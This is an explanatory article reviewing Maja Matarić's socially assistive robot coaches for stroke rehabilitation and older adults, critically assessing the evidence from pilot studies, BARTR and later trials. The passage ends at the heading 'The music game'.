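# Maja Matarić's robot coaches for stroke patients, people with dementia and older adults

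## Why build a robot coach that does not touch the patient

Maja Matarić, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, helped found socially assistive robotics, the design of robots that help people through speech, gesture and observation instead of physical force. After earning a doctorate at MIT and working on teams of cooperating robots, in the early 2000s she began working on robots that coach people through exercise, first stroke survivors and later people with dementia and healthy older adults.

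### Arm weakness and constraint-induced therapy

A stroke cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain or causes bleeding there, and it often leaves one side of the body weak. According to the current guideline of the American Heart Association and American Stroke Association, 48 to 57 per cent of patients have arm weakness in the first week (Richards, Ifejika and colleagues, 2026, *2026 Guideline for Adult Stroke Rehabilitation and Recovery*). Many of them still have limited use of the arm six months later.

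Many stroke survivors stop using the weak arm even for movements it can still make, which rehabilitation researchers call learned nonuse. The idea comes from experiments in which surgeons cut the nerves carrying sensation from one of a monkey's forelimbs. The monkeys stopped using that limb, although the nerves that drive its muscles still worked (Taub, Uswatte and colleagues, 2006). Behavioural training could get them to use it extensively again, and in the late 1980s researchers began adapting the training techniques into a treatment for people (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014, *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*).

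The psychologist Edward Taub proposed that something similar happens to stroke patients. Division 22's *foundations from the Foundation*, a history written for rehabilitation psychologists, outlines the process. Soon after the stroke, the patient tries to move the weak arm and fails. The good arm works, so the patient relies on it more and more, and therapists of the time often taught patients to do this. Even if the weak arm later regains some ability, the patient does not find out, having stopped trying to use it.

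Constraint-induced therapy targets the habit directly. *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* (2007), by Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues, describes the version they took as their model. The patient wears a mitt on the good arm for all fourteen waking hours of the day and does as much as possible with the weak one. For up to six of those hours, the patient practises ordinary tasks such as moving pencils between bins, turning newspaper pages or putting magazines on a shelf. A therapist watches, encourages and suggests better movements, but never moves the arm.

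The mitt gives the therapy its name, but Morris, Taub and Mark (2006), in *Constraint-induced movement therapy*, questioned the common belief that it is the main active ingredient. If they are right, the gains come more from the practice and from whatever keeps the patient practising, which is the part a coach can influence.

Richards and colleagues recommend repetitive, graded practice of everyday tasks and name constraint-induced therapy as one way to provide it. They give this recommendation their strongest grade (Class 1) and their highest rating for evidence (Level A). Constraint-induced therapy suits people with mild weakness. Canadian Stroke Best Practices reserves the intensive form for patients who can bend the wrist back at least 20 degrees and straighten the fingers at least 10.

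The research behind the therapy is weaker than those grades suggest. In *Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy in the Rehabilitation of Adults After Stroke*, Conchillo-Liria, Cavero-Redondo and colleagues (2026) examined 25 systematic reviews and 16 meta-analyses and concluded that the therapy works. But they rated the certainty of the evidence on arm function as low or very low in 23 of these works, and the certainty for daily activities and quality of life as very low throughout. The pooled gains in arm function they list range from 0.09 to 0.56 standard deviations. They also list gains of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.23 for daily activities and call them statistically significant, although all three confidence intervals include zero. Matarić's model was therefore sound, but it has better support for improving arm movement than for helping patients manage daily life.

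### From therapist to robot

Matarić's argument starts from the observation that the therapist does not touch the patient. If patients can improve with encouragement and spoken advice alone, a machine that only talks and watches might do part of the therapist's job. Matarić and her co-authors also argued that no health service can give every patient a therapist for up to six hours a day. They proposed the robot as an addition to therapists and existing treatments, not a replacement for either.

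Two years earlier, in *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*, Feil-Seifer and Matarić had estimated the need at over thirty million patient days a year in the United States, based on more than 730,000 strokes and six weeks of therapy for each. That is surely too high, because only about half of patients have a weak arm in the first week, fewer have the mild weakness that the therapy suits, and a course commonly lasts two weeks.

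Even a much smaller figure would leave a gap, and the gap has not closed. The standard form of the therapy takes 35 hours of one-to-one, in-person sessions, according to *Synchronous Home-Based Telerehabilitation of the Upper Extremity Following Stroke* (2025). In Australia, a 2024 audit of 103 rehabilitation services found that clinicians did not routinely provide the recommended amount of arm training or the most effective kinds, and that patients practised little between sessions. *Promoting the use of evidence (PROMOTE) in upper limb stroke rehabilitation* (2026), the protocol for a trial meant to improve this care, summarises the audit.

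A robot is only one way to save therapists' time. *Constraint-induced movement therapy reduced shoulder pain and improved function* (Sefastsson, Brändström and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish programme that ran for six hours a day with four patients to each therapist. Therapists can also supervise the therapy remotely. *Exploring Therapists’ Experiences of an Educational Website to Support Telehealth Delivery* (2025) describes a three-week remote version that takes less of their time than the usual programme. Taub's group was already automating the treatment when Matarić began. The publication list at the University of Alabama at Birmingham includes a 2005 paper on AutoCITE, a system that delivers the therapy with less effort from therapists. The shortage of therapists is therefore a reason to build something, but it doesn't show that a sociable robot is the right choice. To justify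 building one, the robot would have to get people to practise more, or more willingly, than these alternatives do.

Safety was the other reason to avoid contact. Most stroke rehabilitation robots of the time worked by physical contact, and some moved the patient's arm under power. Matarić and her co-authors thought the resulting safety concerns could prevent a new therapy from being introduced. A robot that does not touch the patient avoids most of that danger, so Feil-Seifer and Matarić expected it to be easier to test and deploy.

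This argument is weaker than it was. Richards and colleagues report that adverse events with arm-training robots are uncommon, and consider the robots safe for practice without a therapist present. But they recommend the robots for moderate to severe weakness, and a hands-off coach can do little for an arm that the patient cannot move unaided, so the two kinds of machine largely serve different patients.

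### What makes a robot socially assistive

In 2005, Feil-Seifer and Matarić defined socially assistive robotics as the overlap of two existing fields. Assistive robots, such as robotic wheelchairs and mechanical arms for disabled people, give aid or support to a human user. Socially interactive robots, a term they took from a survey led by the roboticist Terrence Fong, have some form of interaction as their main task. A socially assistive robot helps its user through social interaction, without physical contact.

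The definition includes a purpose as well as a method. Feil-Seifer and Matarić wanted close and effective interaction to produce "measurable progress in convalescence, rehabilitation, learning", whereas designers of socially interactive robots want it for its own sake. They saw that a robot might appeal to its user but have no measurable effect on rehabilitation, or have an effect without appealing to the user. A patient might also not do the task even if the robot prompted them correctly.

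They also asked why a machine that never needs to touch anyone should be a robot rather than a computer or a handheld organiser. Their answer was that people readily attribute goals and intentions to even very simple moving objects, so a robot's embodiment, its physical presence in the room, should make it more engaging than a screen. They wrote that it was still an open question whether more engagement leads to better results in therapy.

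### The Pioneer robot and Bandit

The first machine was a Pioneer 2DX, a standard wheeled research base. *Hands-off assistive robotics for post-stroke arm rehabilitation* (Eriksson, Matarić and Winstein, 2005) reported its first trials with stroke patients. A scanning laser found and tracked the patient's legs so that the robot could follow, and the laser and sonar sensors kept it from running into things. A camera on top could pan, tilt and zoom, and also served as a head that the robot could shake or turn towards or away from the patient. A speaker played sound effects and either recorded or synthetic speech, and a sensor strapped to the patient's weak arm sent movement data to the robot wirelessly. The Pioneer had no arms, so it could ask for an exercise but could not demonstrate it.

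Bandit, the later robot, is a humanoid from the waist up, with movable arms and an expressive face, mounted on a wheeled base. By 2010 it was leading older people through exercises at Southern California Presbyterian Homes. Senior Housing News' *The Future Face Of Senior Fitness?* reported that users copied its movements and that it could also copy theirs.

### The claim about motivation

Both machines are based on the assumption that people give up their exercises mainly because they lack motivation. In the 2007 paper, Matarić and her co-authors wrote that studies had shown this to be the major cause of poor adherence, meaning failure to keep up a prescribed exercise programme over weeks or months. If so, a robot that could provide "tireless motivation" would address the main problem.

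The evidence for this is thin. Matarić and colleagues cite one work, J. Kiratli's contribution to a Denver conference, on telehealth technology for monitoring the home exercise of people with spinal cord injury. The meeting notice, NCHPAD's *Conference on Exercise and Recreational Technologies* (2006), describes an event about exercise and recreation equipment for people with disabilities, with tele-exercise as one of many topics. A single conference contribution on a different condition cannot establish what stops stroke survivors from exercising, let alone people with dementia or healthy people in their eighties.

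The motivation claim could still be true, but there are several other possible explanations. One is learned nonuse, in which a patient may badly want to recover but still reach for the cup with the good hand out of habit. Depression is another, and the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) describes it as a common complication that can interfere with rehabilitation. In the Australian services, part of the problem also seems to have been that nobody had given patients a programme to keep up. A robot's reminders might well help against habit, but it is much less clear that they would help against depression. The 2007 paper does not show that the motivation claim is true, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis that the robot studies might test.

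### Four outcomes to keep apart

Matarić told Senior Housing News that the aim was to "both inspire and motivate people to exercise regularly in their homes". That is a demanding standard, because a person can enjoy an hour with a robot and do everything it asks without exercising regularly at home. The robot studies measured several things, and it helps to separate four of them.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical evidence |
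|---|---|---|
| Liking the robot | The user enjoys it or approves of it | Questionnaires and interviews |
| In-session compliance | The user does what the robot asks while it is present | Repetitions or minutes of exercise during a session |
| Adherence | The user keeps up a prescribed programme over weeks or months | Exercise done, compared with exercise prescribed |
| Recovery or better health | The user's body or mind works better | Tests of arm function, fitness, memory or daily activities, before and after |

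The early papers do not clearly separate the middle two rows of the table. In 2007, Matarić and her co-authors explained "compliance" as "adherence to the exercises", but they meant behaviour during sessions of about an hour. Motivation has no row because researchers do not observe it directly. They infer it, usually from what people say they enjoyed or how much they did.

Good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on another. Taub, Uswatte and their co-authors pointed out in 2006 that how well stroke patients move the weak arm when asked to in a laboratory can differ widely from how much they use it unasked in daily life, so researchers have to measure both. For example, a patient who lifts the arm every time a robot asks may still not use it at dinner.

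Each outcome also needs a comparison. A control condition is a version of the experiment that leaves out the ingredient under test and keeps everything else as similar as possible. In 2006, Taub, Uswatte and colleagues tested constraint-induced therapy this way in *A Placebo-Controlled Trial of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy for Upper Extremity After Stroke*. They noted that earlier studies had found benefits, but that nobody had yet published an experiment with a credible placebo group, meaning patients who receive a plausible treatment without the supposed active part. Until then, sceptics could attribute some of the benefit to attention and hope.

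What a good result shows about a robot coach depends on what the robot was compared with. If people exercise more with a robot that prompts them than they do alone without prompts, the prompts may have made the difference, and a recorded voice might have worked as well. To show that the robot's body helps, researchers have to compare the robot with the same coach on a screen. To show that it can fill in for a therapist, they would need to compare it with a therapist.

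Another problem is the novelty effect, in which people take extra interest in a device because it is new and the interest fades with use. Matarić and her co-authors cited earlier work in which people's involvement with a social robot declined over several weeks. They expected a stroke coach to work with a patient for many hours a day over several months. Enthusiasm in the first hour is weak evidence that a patient will stay interested that long, and only repeated sessions over a long period can show whether it lasts.

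## Tracking arm movement and prompting exercise after stroke

### How the first robot worked

The Pioneer robot based all its coaching on one measurement, the movement of the patient's weak arm. The wireless motion sensor worn on that arm let the patient walk around indoors or outdoors without having to stay in front of a camera.

The software used these data to calculate the angle between the arm and the vertical. That angle is close to zero when the arm hangs at the patient's side and grows as the arm rises towards a shelf, so the software treated a raised arm as a reach. The robot prompted the patient to use the arm after it had been still for some time, and offered praise when the arm had been active. It also kept a log of the movements, which rehabilitation staff could use to adjust the therapy.

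This coaching is simpler than that in constraint-induced therapy, where the therapist also suggests better ways to move. The robot had little basis for such advice because it relied on a single sensor that tracked up-and-down movement. It also could not detect what the hand was carrying. One patient discovered that lifting an empty hand counted as shelving a magazine, and enjoyed fooling the robot as a game. Matarić and colleagues addressed this by counting the magazines on the shelf.

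### Six people, 36 runs

The pilot study took place in rehabilitation research laboratories at the University of Southern California. Each person did two activities. One was shelving magazines, which the researchers could make harder by using heavier magazines or a higher shelf. The other was any activity the person chose that moved the weak arm, for which the researchers measured compliance by the total time the person spent on it.

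Each person did both activities with the robot behaving in three different ways:

- It gave only sound effects, such as beeps and pings when the arm moved.
- It spoke in a synthesised voice and gave each prompt or encouragement only once.
- It spoke in a recorded human voice, male in some runs and female in others, and repeated its prompts and encouragement.

That makes six runs per person and 36 in all. Each person took part for about an hour, so a run cannot have lasted much more than ten minutes.

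The researchers expected a livelier and more persistent robot to win more approval and better compliance. But the design changed the voice and the persistence together, so the study could not show whether people preferred the third version because it sounded human or because it kept encouraging them. Everyone preferred the recorded voice to the synthesised one. The researchers also reported that men generally preferred female voices and women male ones, but only two participants were women.

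It isn't clear how many of the six participants had had a stroke. Matarić and colleagues describe three sessions with two people each, the first with "a non-patient user" and the other two with stroke survivors, but then give the sex and age of "the six stroke patients". If the first description is right, there were at most five stroke survivors and perhaps only four.

### The claim of better compliance

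According to Matarić and colleagues, compliance was "much higher" with the robot than in a control condition with no robot and no prompting. This is the most important claim in the paper because it concerns what people did, not just what they liked. Yet the paper contains no counts of magazines, minutes of exercise or statistical test to support it. All 36 runs used the robot, so the control runs must have been extra, but Matarić and colleagues do not report how many people did them or for how long. Shortly afterwards they write that "No specific analysis was performed of patient compliance", and refer readers to two other papers, one of them on matching the robot's personality to the user's.

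Both statements can be true if the researchers saw a large difference but never analysed it. In that case, the claim is only an impression. Even a measured difference could have come from the prompts alone, because the control condition removed both the prompts and the robot. The researchers also count the difference as support for their hypothesis that a lively robot would do better than a dull one, but a comparison with no robot cannot test that.

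Eriksson and colleagues had claimed less in the abstract of their 2005 paper, reporting that patients were positive about the approach and responded well to more active and animated behaviour, without mentioning compliance. The pilot roughly supports this weaker claim, although the 2007 paper gives no questionnaire scores either.

The descriptions of individual patients are more informative than the general claims. They show that enjoying the robot and exercising did not always go together in this small group. Some patients did what the robot asked but seemed uninterested in it. Others were so taken with it that they played with it instead of doing the exercises, and one led it around the room, outside and down a long corridor.

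### Would the interest last?

Matarić and colleagues accepted that the robot's novelty had engaged some people, but argued that it could not explain the results. They thought an hour was long enough for the novelty to fade or disappear, and people's behaviour towards the robot stayed the same throughout. Some participants also carried on exercising after the experiment ended, which the researchers took as evidence of better compliance "well beyond any novelty effect".

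None of this is convincing. An hour is very short compared with the months of use the researchers intended, or with the weeks it took for interest to fade in the earlier robot study they cited. Behaviour would also stay steady over an hour if the novelty had not yet begun to wear off, and the design may have kept renewing that novelty, since the robot's manner or the activity changed with every run. The people who carried on exercising did so after the researchers had stopped collecting data, so nobody recorded how long they continued, and the study did not compare them with people who had exercised without a robot.

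### How a laboratory pilot became a home result

Later writers have sometimes credited this work with more than it showed. Obiedat, Ardehali and Smith wrote in a 2018 conference paper, *Next Generation Of Assistive Social Robotics*, that using Matarić's robot increased compliance with rehabilitation exercises in people's homes. They cited *Socially assistive robotics for stroke and mild TBI rehabilitation* (Matarić, Tapus and colleagues, 2009), which extended the project to mild traumatic brain injury.

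The abstract of the 2009 paper describes a therapy "aimed at in-home use" and a project to develop and evaluate it, but reports no home trial and no result on compliance. Riek (2015), in *Robotics Technology in Mental Health Care*, summarised the paper's evidence as several small, non-randomised pilot studies, each with two people, that found positive effects on encouraging activity. Two people per study matches the sessions of the earlier pilot, and Obiedat and colleagues illustrate their claim with a picture of the free-movement exercises, also part of that pilot. Most likely they thought the robot had been tested in homes because the researchers hoped to use it there. A claim about adherence at home would need a different source.

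### Coaching styles with Bandit

In *Socially Assistive Robotics for Guiding Motor Task Practice*, Wade, Parnandi and colleagues (2011) studied how a robot should coach. They recruited four men and three women, aged 41 to 73, who had had a stroke three to ten years earlier. All could lift a full can of soda with the weak arm and hold it up for five seconds. A physical therapist scored their arms on the Fugl-Meyer assessment, a standard rating of arm movement with a maximum of 66. The individual scores run from 37 to 56, although Wade and colleagues give the range elsewhere as 44 to 66.

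The task was a wire puzzle. The participant held a wand with a ring at its tip and moved the ring along a bent wire and back, as fast as possible and without touching the wire. Rings from 12 down to 3 centimetres across made the task progressively harder. The humanoid Bandit gave instructions, stayed silent during each attempt, and afterwards reported the time and the number of touches. It also offered congratulations, with more praise and nodding for better performances. There were three sessions on different days, each with three 15-minute blocks of practice, and every block used a different coaching style:

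- In the Challenge style, Bandit moved the participant to a smaller ring after two successes and back to a larger one after more than three attempts without improvement.
- In the Choice style, Bandit asked the participant to pick the ring.
- In the Continuous style, Bandit worked through the rings in a fixed order, whatever the participant did or wanted.

Wade and colleagues expected people to prefer the two styles that responded to them. After each session, participants rated how much they trusted the robot, wanted more contact with it and felt distant from it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. The median was 6.0 for Choice, 5.5 for Challenge and 5.0 for Continuous, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.267). With seven people, only a strong preference would have been detectable. The test was also unsuitable because it assumed the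 63 scores were independent, when each person had supplied nine.

The participants also picked one or more styles in answer to more direct questions. The table shows how many times they chose each style over the three sessions.

| Question | Challenge | Choice | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which did you enjoy most? | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Which frustrated you most? | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| In which did you feel you performed better? | 5 | 9 | 6 |
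| Which felt more interactive? | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| In which did the robot seem most aware of your actions? | 8 | 10 | 14 |

The fixed routine ranked first for enjoyment, and even for apparent awareness, though it was the only style that didn't respond to the person. These counts are too small to prove that people like a fixed routine, but they don't support the idea that a more responsive coach is more motivating. Wade and colleagues found that the Challenge style's rules for moving to a smaller ring allowed far fewer touches than people typically made, which could explain the frustration.

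When participants could choose a ring, some always picked the largest, which was the easiest. Patients may enjoy that freedom but get less demanding practice than graded therapy calls for.

The study could not show whether Bandit made anyone practise more, because everyone had the robot and the researchers fixed the length of practice in advance. They used the times and touches mainly to confirm that people performed worse on harder puzzles. Since they also gave people a harder puzzle at each session, any improvement in arm control would have been hard to see in the averages.

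### BARTR: a robot test of arm nonuse

More than a decade later, Matarić's group returned to learned nonuse. *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals* (Dennler, Cain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system they built to measure it, the Bimanual Arm Reaching Test with a Robot (BARTR).

The existing tests have limitations. The Motor Activity Log relies on patients' memory of how they used the arm over several days or a week. In the Actual Amount of Use Test, testers secretly film patients doing 14 everyday tasks, such as pulling out a chair, and then have them repeat the tasks with the weak arm as far as they can. Once patients know about the filming, they can't take the test again in the same way.

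USC Viterbi's *New Robotic System Assesses Mobility After Stroke* (2023) describes BARTR, which uses two robots. The participant starts with both hands on a 3D-printed box with touch sensors, and a robot arm moves a button to 100 places in front of them. A socially assistive robot explains the task, cues each reach and gives positive feedback. In the first phase, participants press the button with whichever hand will get there fastest and most accurately. In the second, they may use only the weak hand. Each phase takes about 20 minutes.

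Statistical models then estimate, for points across the space, how likely the person is to choose each hand, whether the weak hand can reach the button, and how long the reach takes. The researchers use these estimates to calculate a nonuse score, with ten adults without stroke as the baseline. The results can also show where nonuse occurs. One participant readily used the weak right arm for low targets on that side but tended to avoid it for high ones, which a test on a flat table would miss.

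Fourteen stroke survivors supplied usable data, and twelve of them completed all three sessions. Most had fairly mild weakness, with a median Fugl-Meyer score of 59.5 out of 66. Dennler and colleagues reported three main findings:

- BARTR scores rose and fell with scores on the secret filming test (correlation 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking).
- Scores were consistent across sessions, with a reliability of 0.908 out of 1. That figure applies to the average of three sessions, and it implies about 0.77 for a single one.
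- Participants rated the system as easier to use than the researchers' threshold for an above-average product.

Agreement was much higher between the second and third sessions (0.95) than between the first and second (0.66). The researchers therefore recommend a short practice session before the real test.

This is better evidence than the 2007 pilot produced, but it supports BARTR only as a way to measure nonuse. BARTR is not a treatment, and the researchers did not try to reduce nonuse or test the coaching robot separately. In interviews, one participant liked being prompted by something that did not judge or get tired, and some said they would miss the robot. But everyone had the same robot and received 50 dollars per session, so good attendance is weak evidence that the robot motivated them.

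BARTR is only indirectly useful for studying motivation. A trial of a robot coach could use the test before and after treatment to see whether patients had started choosing the weak arm without prompting. However, the test covers only reaching, not the finger movements that many daily tasks require. It is also not ready for unsupervised use at home. The robot arm left its permitted space only once in more than 8,000 reaches, but a robotics specialist was there to correct it.

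### Longer trials by other groups

In *A robot goes to rehab*, Feingold-Polak, Barzel and Levy-Tzedek (2021) described a system for stroke patients in Israel built around Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. They wrote, fourteen years after Matarić's pilot, that there were still "no data on the motivating benefit" of such robots in long-term use after stroke.

The system that Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek studied turned practical tasks into seven sets of games and could run with the robot Pepper or with a computer alone. This allowed them to compare the robot with a screen, a comparison Matarić's stroke pilot lacked. *Insights from a Long-Term in-the-Wild Study with Post-Stroke Patients* (2021) reported on 20 patients who used the system in a clinic for five to seven weeks, ten with the robot and ten with the computer.

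The group then published a randomised trial, *Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Feingold-Polak, Barzel and Levy-Tzedek, 2024). It assigned 33 patients to the robot plus usual care, the computer plus usual care, or usual care alone. Those in the first two groups trained three times a week for 15 sessions. The robot group improved significantly in smoothness of movement, on the Fugl-Meyer assessment and on the Action Research Arm Test, which measures how well people handle objects. Everyone in the robot group gained at least the smallest amount on that test that clinicians regard as important. Neither of the other groups improved significantly on these measures.

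These are the most encouraging results so far for a stroke coach that does not touch the patient, but they do not establish that the robot was better than the computer. In their abstract, Feingold-Polak and colleagues report the change within each group but no direct test between groups. When groups are small, a significant gain in one and a non-significant gain in another can easily differ by chance. Only 26 patients finished, and the 306 sessions held would cover about twenty full courses, or roughly ten for each kind of training. The seven patients who dropped out could also have affected the results, especially if those who were doing badly were more likely to leave.

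The trial is also better evidence about recovery than about motivation. It aimed to compare motor ability and quality of life, and the patients trained at scheduled sessions in a rehabilitation centre's outpatient unit, according to *Sensor-Based Hand and Upper-Limb Movement Intention Recognition in Post-Stroke Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review. Patients who attend a clinic three times a week have staff and appointments to keep them going, so the trial doesn't show whether they would do the same exercises alone at home with only a robot to remind them.

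Another group's three-month pilot in Vienna, for people with weak arms after stroke or brain injury, found that robot coaches can help motivate patients, according to The Next Web's *Robot coaches are reading brain signals to support stroke rehabilitation* (2024). Those coaches also read brain signals, which Matarić's did not, so even a firm result would be hard to apply to a robot that only watches and talks.

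## Adjusting the robot to the user, and the music game for dementia

The stroke patients in the first pilot reacted to the robot in very different ways, and Matarić's group thought personality might explain why. In *Encouraging Physical Therapy Compliance with a Hands-Off Mobile Robot* (2006), Rachel Kirby (publishing as Gockley) and Matarić expected people's personalities to correlate with the robot behaviour they preferred. They built a mobile robot to monitor and encourage stroke patients and ran a pilot study. The abstract includes the personality hypothesis, but it reports only that the robot's presence and behaviour can influence how well people comply with physical therapy, not which behaviour suits whom.

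### Extroverted and introverted robots

Tapus, Ţăpuş and Matarić (2008), in *User—robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy*, made the hypothesis more specific. They started from the similarity-attraction principle, which holds that people like others whose personalities resemble their own. They used only one of the three dimensions in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model of personality, the one that runs from introversion to extroversion.

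Tapus and colleagues gave the robot a personality through its distance from the user, its movement and its speech. The extroverted version challenged people in a loud, high-pitched voice, with lines such as "Concentrate on your exercise!" The introverted version praised them gently in a lower, quieter voice. The researchers predicted that extroverts would prefer the challenging robot and introverts the nurturing one.

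The participants were healthy volunteers, not stroke patients, although the title names stroke therapy. They used their non-dominant arm as a stand-in for a weak one. The first experiment had 19 participants, 12 extroverts and 7 introverts, all aged 18 to 30 and nearly all students.

The robot was the armless Pioneer. Each person had one session with a matching robot and one with a mismatched robot. Each session had four four-minute tasks: drawing on an easel, lifting books onto a shelf, moving pencils between bins and turning newspaper pages. People could end the session at any time by saying "stop". The table shows how many of the 16 minutes they stayed on average.

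| | Extroverted robot | Introverted robot |
|---|---|---|
| Extroverts | 8.11 | 5.21 |
| Introverts | 6.10 | 7.41 |

Extroverts and introverts both stayed longer with the robot whose personality matched their own. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant with each robot (p = 0.006 for the extroverted robot and 0.005 for the introverted one).

However, the speech recogniser sometimes mistook breathing or background noise for "stop" or "no" and ended the session early, so the minutes are an imperfect measure of how long people wanted to continue. Tapus and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one, unless one group made more noise.

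The questionnaire results were consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 7, extroverts rated the extroverted robot 4.91 for similarity to their own personality and the introverted robot 3.16. Introverts rated the extroverted robot 3.57 and the introverted robot 4.57. The researchers counted this as support for their predictions about preference, though a person can recognise a similar personality without preferring it. They also did not report how many exercises people completed with each robot, so staying longer may not have meant exercising more.

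### How the robot adapted during a session

The next version of the robot adjusted its own behaviour using policy gradient reinforcement learning, in which software tries small changes to its settings and moves towards the ones that earn higher scores. The score was the amount of exercise participants did. They moved pencils from a bin on their left to one on their right, which stood on a scale that measured their progress.

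The software could vary three things:

- **Speaking style**, with four options. For extroverts these ranged from coach-like ("Move! Move!") to encouragement-based, and for introverts from supportive to nurturing.
- **Distance**, with three options: 0.7, 1.2 or 1.7 metres for extroverts, and 1.2, 1.7 or 2.2 metres for introverts.
- **Speed**, with three options: 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 metres per second for extroverts, and 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 for introverts.

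That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible combinations for each personality type.

Every second, the software counted the exercises the person had done in the previous 15 seconds. It averaged these counts over a 60-second trial to get a score for the current settings. If the score fell below 7, which is equivalent to 28 exercises a minute, the software began a round of adaptation. After ten minutes the threshold dropped to 6, because people slow down as they tire, whatever the robot does.

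In each round, the software tried five variations for 60 seconds each. It made each variation by randomly moving every setting up one step, down one step or not at all. Suppose an extrovert scores only 6.5 with a very challenging robot that stands 1.2 metres away and moves at 0.2 metres per second. One round might then go as follows (the scores are invented).

| Trial | Style | Distance | Speed | Score |
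|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coach-like | 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 6.8 |
| 2 | Very challenging | 0.7 m | 0.3 m/s | 7.6 |
| 3 | Stimulating | 1.2 m | 0.1 m/s | 7.1 |
| 4 | Stimulating | 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 7.8 |
| 5 | Very challenging | 1.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 6.2 |

The software evaluates each setting separately. For distance, the three trials at 0.7 metres average 7.4, against 7.1 at 1.2 metres and 6.2 at 1.7 metres, so the robot moves closer. The stimulating style (7.45) and the fastest speed (7.6) score highest by the same calculation. The robot therefore ends the round with a combination it did not try in any of the five trials.

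The example also shows how little evidence supports each choice. Only one minute of data supports the fastest speed, and the robot was also standing close during that minute. Because of tiredness, a trial in the second minute is also not comparable with one in the sixth. The lower threshold late in the session prevents some needless changes but does not solve this problem.

Sessions lasted 15 minutes, but trying all 36 combinations would take 36 minutes. Even if the robot spent the whole session adapting, it could complete only three rounds, or 15 trials. Because a style could change by only one step per round, moving from one end of the range to the other would take all three rounds. Tapus and colleagues acknowledged that a session could end before the robot found the best settings. They argued that this matters less for real patients, who need many sessions, because the robot could continue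 learning from one session to the next.

### Did the adaptation work?

Tapus and colleagues tested the system in two experiments, each with 12 healthy people aged 19 to 35. For 11 of the 12 people in the first, the style the robot used most was their stated favourite. For the other person, the robot started with the style furthest from their preference and reached the right one only at the end. The most-used distance matched the person's preference in nine cases. Speed matched less often, and many participants could not tell the three speeds apart.

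The second experiment replaced the four styles with four recorded voices, male or female and with or without a foreign accent. In nine cases the robot mostly used the person's favourite voice, and in the other three it mostly used their second choice. It did worse on distance and speed, perhaps because the changes of voice distracted people. The researchers planned to vary one setting at a time in future.

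The software often settled on behaviour that people said they liked. But people stated their preferences after the session, and some may have named the style they had heard most. More importantly, the algorithm was meant to increase exercise, and Tapus and colleagues neither report exercise totals nor compare the robot with one that kept its settings fixed. Their conclusion that adaptation can improve performance therefore goes beyond their results.

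It is even further from the aim Tapus and Matarić (2007) set out in *Socially Assistive Robots*. They wanted a robot to have a lasting effect on patients' willingness to do their therapy, even when it wasn't prompting them, which a 15-minute session with a healthy volunteer cannot test.

*Look Like Me* (Andrist, Mutlu and Tapus, 2015) also supported personality matching. The researchers first recorded four pairs of people, in which one person taught the other a puzzle and encouraged them to continue. The two pairs with matching personalities kept going for 1,369 and 703 seconds, and the two mismatched pairs for 320 and 295. The researchers used these recordings to design a robot's gaze, with the extroverted version looking at the user more. In a laboratory study with 40 people, matching the robot's gaze to the user's personality increased their motivation to keep doing a repetitive task.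 Andrist and colleagues also stressed that researchers need to consider intrinsic motivation, meaning how much people want to do the activity for its own sake. These results make the matching effect more plausible, but the task was a puzzle, so the effect may not carry over to months of arm exercises.

### Preference and performance can differ

Personality matching is most useful if people perform best with the robot they like best. Tapus and colleagues cited earlier research in which people enjoyed humorous robots but complied with more serious ones. A group at Carnegie Mellon University has since examined directly whether people perform best with the robot they prefer, using a robot exercise coach (Kaushik, Hata and colleagues, 2025, *Choosing Robot Feedback Style to Optimize Human Exercise Performance*).

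The coach was Quori, a humanoid that Matarić helped design. Participants did bicep curls and raised their arms to the side while a camera tracked their joints. The software divided the movement into repetitions and compared each one with recordings of good form and common mistakes. Quori then praised or corrected the person in either a firm or an encouraging style. The firm style included little encouragement, while the encouraging style softened corrections with positive remarks and used bigger smiles and gestures for praise.

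The researchers combined data from 19 mostly young participants with data from 10 older ones, whose average age was 77. Everyone did one round of exercise with each style. Ten of the 29 had both a style they performed better with and a style they rated more highly, and for seven of those ten the two styles were different.

Asking people in advance did not help much either. Eight of the ten older participants said they preferred encouragement, but six of the ten performed better with the firm style. Only three had named the style that suited them best.

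With only one round per style, a good or bad round could look like an effect of the robot's manner. The researchers also sorted individuals using a confidence interval for the group's average difference, which does not measure the uncertainty about any one person. The exact counts are therefore unreliable. The 2008 adaptation experiments treated preference as a substitute for performance, and these results are still a good reason not to do so.

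Kaushik and colleagues also developed a learning method, a contextual bandit, that estimates how tired the person is, chooses a style, checks whether the next repetition has good form and updates its choices. They tested it on simulated people and then on the recorded sessions, where they estimated how each person would have done with the styles it chose. Estimated performance was better than actual performance in 19 of 29 cases. It was 25 per cent higher for one person, who did 37.5 per cent of repetitions correctly with the firm style and 85.7 per cent with the encouraging one.

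The method could outperform the actual sessions fairly easily, because those sessions gave people their worse style about half the time. When someone did about equally well with both styles, the method often had too few repetitions to learn from, much as the 2008 robot had too few minutes. Nobody had yet exercised with the adaptive coach, and the researchers planned to test it against one that does not adapt.

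A coach could also adjust how often it gives feedback. Kaushik and Simmons (2026), in *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot*, asked people aged 60 and over to judge videos of a robot giving spoken and silent feedback at different rates. Participants generally preferred more frequent feedback when it came through expressions and gestures, which can be less overwhelming than speech. But they were watching rather than exercising, so the study can't show which rate helps people exercise better.

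### The music game

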